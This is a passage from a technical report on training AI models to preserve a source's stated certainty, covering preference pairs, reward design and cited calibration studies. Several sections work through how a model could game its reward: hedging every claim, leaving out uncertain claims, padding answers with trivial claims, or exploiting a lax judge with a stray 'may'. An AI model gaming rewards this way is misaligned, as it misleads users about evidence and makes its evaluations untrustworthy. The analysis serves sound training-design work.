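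The twins stop the model from linking hedges to a topic. If every training page about an unfamiliar drug used "may", the model could learn to hedge whenever it met an unfamiliar name. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* includes a prompt that could help write the twins. The prompt contains a sentence and a list of target hedging words, with an instruction to rewrite the sentence at that level of confidence without changing its meaning. The rewrites still need checking, because the model may change more than the hedge.

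A developer could use Du and colleagues' labelled pairs as training examples, but would first have to correct the faulty labels, because they would teach a model to attach hedges to the wrong disease. The developer would also have to add findings stated without hedges from other sources.

Supervised training is inherently weak at teaching a model to keep the source's certainty because most of the words it rewards the model for predicting are ones the model would have written anyway. For the answer "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if the early signal holds", it rewards the model for predicting all twelve words, not only the ones that express uncertainty.

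### Preference pairs

A preference pair puts the effort where it matters. It contains one input and two answers, one marked as better. For the Velorin page, the better answer would say "could cut" and the worse one "cuts", with every other word the same. The usual training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For each pair, it minimises

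loss = −log σ(β × m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, and

m = log(new probability of the better answer / old probability) − log(new probability of the worse answer / old probability)

Suppose training doubles the probability of "could cut" and halves the probability of "cuts". Then m = log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

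A model could achieve this by hedging more on every page, so each pair needs a second pair with the preference reversed. The second pair uses a matching page that reports a completed trial, where "cuts" is the better answer and "could cut" is the worse one. The table shows the loss for three possible changes in the model.

| Change in the model | Hedged page | Firm page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
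| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Hedges more on both pages | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| Hedges more on the hedged page and less on the firm one | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

When the training set includes both the page with "could" and the matching page without it, hedging more in every answer is worse than no change. The model can reduce its total error only by responding to whether the page contains the hedge. Other pairs should differ only in the condition ("if the early signal holds") or the speaker ("according to the manufacturer"), because a model trained only on "could" may still drop an "if".

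The closest published experiment, in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how faithfully models summarise claims they reject. The researchers wrote pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which the model accepted in one version and rejected in the other, and measured how much less often models summarised the rejected claim faithfully. In one openly documented model, Tülu 3 (70B), the gap was 4.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO. The researchers suspect that ordinary preference data marks a faithful summary of a false or harmful claim as the worse answer.

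Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the better answer, and rerunning only the DPO stage, reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers affects how a model reports its sources. It is weaker evidence about hedges, because the documents stated their claims firmly and the faults included refusals and reversals as well as softened wording.

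In the experiment, which used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models almost never reversed a claim. Their most common fault was weakening it. A training set in which every firm claim is easy to believe would not correct this. Some training pairs should therefore use a source that firmly states a doubtful claim. The better answer would attribute the claim accurately, and the worse one would soften it.

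### A reward for each claim

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and software scores them. A common method is to have the model answer each question several times and then make the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. If two of eight answers keep the source's "could", those two become more probable. If none of them keep it, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question, which is a good reason to start with supervised examples.

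A simple reward for a set of claims is

reward = −(a × I + b × D + c × M)

where I is the number of claims that the answers inflate, D the number they deflate and M the number they leave out. The developer chooses the penalties a, b and c. Counting steps on the scale of certainty instead of whole claims would make a change from "could" to "cuts" cost more than one from "could" to "probably cuts".

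Suppose the training questions call for 100 claims, 60 firm and 40 hedged, and the model leaves none out. The table gives the total penalty under four choices of a and b.

| What the model does | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.5, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| Always hedges | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Gets 80% of each group right | 8 | 20 | 24 | 104 |
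| Gets every claim right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training penalizes only overstated certainty, a model that hedges every claim scores as well as one that always matches the source's certainty, and better than one that matches it 80% of the time. Adding "may" to every sentence is far easier to learn than reading the source closely, so the model would probably learn to hedge everything.

With equal penalties, never hedging gives a total penalty of 40 and always hedging gives 60. The model can get below 40 only by telling hedged claims from firm ones. A model that does this badly might still learn never to hedge, because it would have to be right about more than 60% of each group to do better. Setting a to 1.5 removes this advantage by raising the total penalty for never hedging to 60. Hedging at random also gives 60, so any ability to tell the claims apart lowers the penalty. In general, never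 hedging and always hedging get the same total penalty when a times the number of hedged claims equals b times the number of firm ones. If there are equal numbers of each, equal penalties have this effect.

The last column uses the error weights suggested earlier for a drug guide, 10 for a flattened claim and 2 for a deflated one. Those weights suit the decision to release a system. As training penalties, they would push a weak model towards hedging everything, because reading the source would lower its penalty only if it got more than about 77% of each group right. A developer can train with balanced penalties and still choose between the finished models by how much their errors would harm users.

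### Omissions and padding

If c is zero, the model can get a perfect score by stating the 60 firm claims and leaving out all 40 hedged ones, but users would then not learn about the uncertain claims.

A penalty for omissions fixes this, and its size determines when the model should stay silent. Suppose the model has a probability q of stating a hedged claim at the right level, and any error would inflate it. Stating the claim costs a × (1 − q) on average, and leaving it out costs c. The model therefore does better to state the claim whenever q is above 1 − c/a:

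| c, with a = 1.5 | The model should state a hedged claim if its chance of getting it right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% |

A penalty of about 0.75 for an omission seems a reasonable start. It is still smaller than the penalty for a false promise, but a model that usually reports hedges correctly would not score better by leaving them out. An answer of "not yet known", which counts as an omission, should have a smaller penalty if the user asked for one line.

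The score also needs a fixed list of required claims, written before training. If the software averaged the penalty over all the claims in an answer, the model could dilute its errors by adding more claims. Forty inflated claims out of 100 give an average penalty of 0.40, and adding 100 trivial but accurate claims would halve it to 0.20. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that simple penalties on claims encourage this kind of gaming in long answers. The model's developers weighted each claim by importance so that padding would not hide errors in the main points. With a fixed list, extra claims never earn points, though they can lose points if they distort the source.

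Limiting the number of hedges is a poor substitute for comparing each claim with its source. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) sets such a limit when training image-captioning models, because they could otherwise raise their scores from the judge by hedging systematically. A caption can contain one to three hedges without penalty, depending on its length, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905 (e⁻⁰·¹). This suits captions, because the image usually shows what the model is describing. But if two hedges were allowed, an assistant that accurately reported six tentative findings, with one hedge for each, would lose a third of its reward.

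The judge that assigns the certainty levels is another weak point. Belem and colleagues' pairwise judge could serve, as could the six questions on certainty by Sheth and colleagues, but neither team used them for training. Occasional random errors by the judge only slow learning, but a consistent error is worse because the model will learn to exploit it. If the judge accepts any "may" in the answer, for example, the model could write "Velorin cuts relapses by a third, which may interest patients." The judge should therefore be required to quote the hedge and name the claim it qualifies. On invented pages, the developer already knows the correct level, so the judge has to read only the answer.

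### Keeping the audit's sources out of training

A model can do well on pages it has trained on without having learned to read hedges in general. Splitting the data at random by sentence does not keep those pages out of the audit. If ten news sites reprint one press release about a drug, some copies would land in the training set and others in the audit. All pages with a common origin should go in the same set, along with their twins and every question about them. Documents about one patient should also stay together.

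The invented pages used for training need different names and sentence patterns from those used for testing. Otherwise the model could learn that the third sentence of a test page always contains the hedge. Leaving a few kinds of marker out of training also helps. If a model trained on "may", "could" and "if" also improves on "would have, had patients kept taking it", it has probably learned something broader than a list of words.

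The audit should use a different judge from the one that supplied the reward, and people should check a sample. A model that has learned to exploit a flaw in one judge would get an excellent score from that judge.

### Training a model to express its own confidence

There is much more research on training models to express how sure they are of their own answers than on training them to keep the source's certainty.

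Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It builds its training data in five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate assertions.
3. Compare each assertion with other answers the model gives to the same question. Its confidence is 1 minus the share of those answers that contradict it.
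4. Choose a hedge to match. A confidence of 0.4–0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55–0.7 "likely", and anything above 0.9 "certain".
5. Put the hedged assertions back together.

The model then trains on these answers. For a set of about 5,700 trivia questions with ten answers each, building the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours, on a single high-end chip. These running times should not deter a developer who wants to try something similar with source hedges.

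Eikema and colleagues measured how well each model's wording matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. OLMo2 (13B) scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after FUT. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. On all three models tested, putting the hedge within the sentence worked better than adding a separate sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. Training examples for source hedges should probably also put the hedge within the sentence.

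FUT shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change how a model uses hedges while leaving its answers mostly unchanged. But the method matches hedges to the consistency of the model's answers, and a search assistant needs to match the certainty of its source. Suppose a developer applied it to the Velorin page, and the model answered "by a third" ten times out of ten. No answer contradicts another, so the confidence is 1, and the training example would read "It is certain that Velorin cuts relapses by a third." The model's consistency shows only that it found the same figure each time. Eikema and colleagues tested short questions without retrieved pages, so this problem did not arise.

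Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 (7B) to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". They first trained it on supervised examples. To make each example, they had the model write many paragraphs on one topic, and another model merged these into a summary that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

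Under this reward, a reader who assigns 90% to the correct answer scores log 0.9, or −0.11, but one who assigns 90% to a wrong answer scores at most log 0.1, or −2.30. Over many questions, a reader scores best by stating 60% for claims that are right 60% of the time. The trained model was about as accurate as models trained for accuracy alone, and much better calibrated.

For Velorin, however, this reward could encourage more certainty than the page expresses. If the drug did cut relapses by a third, the answer "I am certain that Velorin cuts relapses by a third" would receive a higher reward than one that kept the page's "could".

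*NOVA* (2026) departs from the sources more openly. It trains a search-augmented model to fall back on its own knowledge when the retrieved passages contradict each other, and to set its confidence accordingly. Its stated aim is better calibration, not resolving every conflict in the evidence. If two completed trials of Velorin disagreed, an assistant trained this way would answer from memory, although the user needs to see both results.

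Hedges are also an unreliable way to convey a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average confidence behind each hedge that 13 models used on 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, the confidence behind a hedge in one part of a question set predicted the confidence behind the same hedge with an average error of 0.11 in the rest of that set and 0.26 in other sets. A model may therefore use "likely" with different levels of confidence when answering questions about history and medicine.

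Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe predictions with phrases such as "very likely" and "highly uncertain". The models generally chose the same phrase each time they saw the same data, but the phrases often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving them precomputed summary figures did not fix this. A model trained to keep the source's certainty has an easier task, because it can copy the writer's "could" without converting it into a probability and back.

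### Stating the page's claim and the model's belief separately

If a page says "could" and the model recalls a successful trial, the answer can report both, as described earlier. Putting them in separate sentences lets training hold each one to its own standard:

| Part of the answer | Example | What training should compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The page's claim | The linked page says Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds. | The page's wording |
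| The model's belief | I recall a completed trial that found a fall of 31%, but I have no source for it. | How often such recollections are right |

The reward for source certainty would apply only to the first sentence, and a calibration reward like that of Band and colleagues would apply only to the second. The wording should make clear whose doubt it is. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) distinguishes "I am uncertain", for a model's own doubt, from "It is uncertain", for doubt in the data.

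*Emergent Unfaithfulness* offers some support for this format. Its rubric allows a faithful summary to include a clearly separate disclaimer, and Gemma 3 (12B) often added one when summarizing claims about sensitive social topics. When the researchers told the model not to add its own knowledge, opinion or judgment, its rate of faithful summaries on those topics fell by 26.3 percentage points. Without the option of a separate disclaimer, it more often altered the claim itself.

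*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports the most detailed test. In its system, a model writes short notes on what it learned in training, and a small trained component estimates how reliable each note is. The model then states what the retrieved text says, what it learned in training, and whether the two agree. If the task requires a single answer, another component chooses one or declines, using the developer's estimate of how often the retrieved text is right.

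They tested it on questions for which they could supply correct, incomplete, false or competing facts. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, while the best other method scored 29.4. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The notes helped most when the model knew the answer but the retrieved facts were false. Qwen got only 8.2% of these questions right when it read the facts in the ordinary way, and 67.0% with the notes.

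The results were worse on subjects where the model's answers from memory were often wrong. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary reading scored 11.4. On a separate test with mostly altered documents, the component that chose the answer was overconfident with Llama. It gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% of them were right. An assistant should therefore leave out the second sentence unless its answers from memory on that subject have proved reliable.

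None of these scores measures whether the first sentence keeps a hedge. The retrieved facts were plain database entries without words like "could" or "if", and the score depended on whether the final answer was true. Pham Van and Tran also set unequal rewards for stating notes, so that a useful note with a 50% chance of being true gets a stated confidence of 67%. This may be sensible for notes that another component will weigh, but in an answer to a user it would overstate how likely the claim is to be true.

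The second sentence also has to come from the model, not from the page. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that a model's "own" answer is not independent of the documents if they are already in its context. After reading that Velorin could cut relapses by a third, a model might report the same figure as something it remembered, and the user would mistake one speculative page for two sources that agree. The developer can avoid this by first asking the model what it knows in a separate request that contains no pages.
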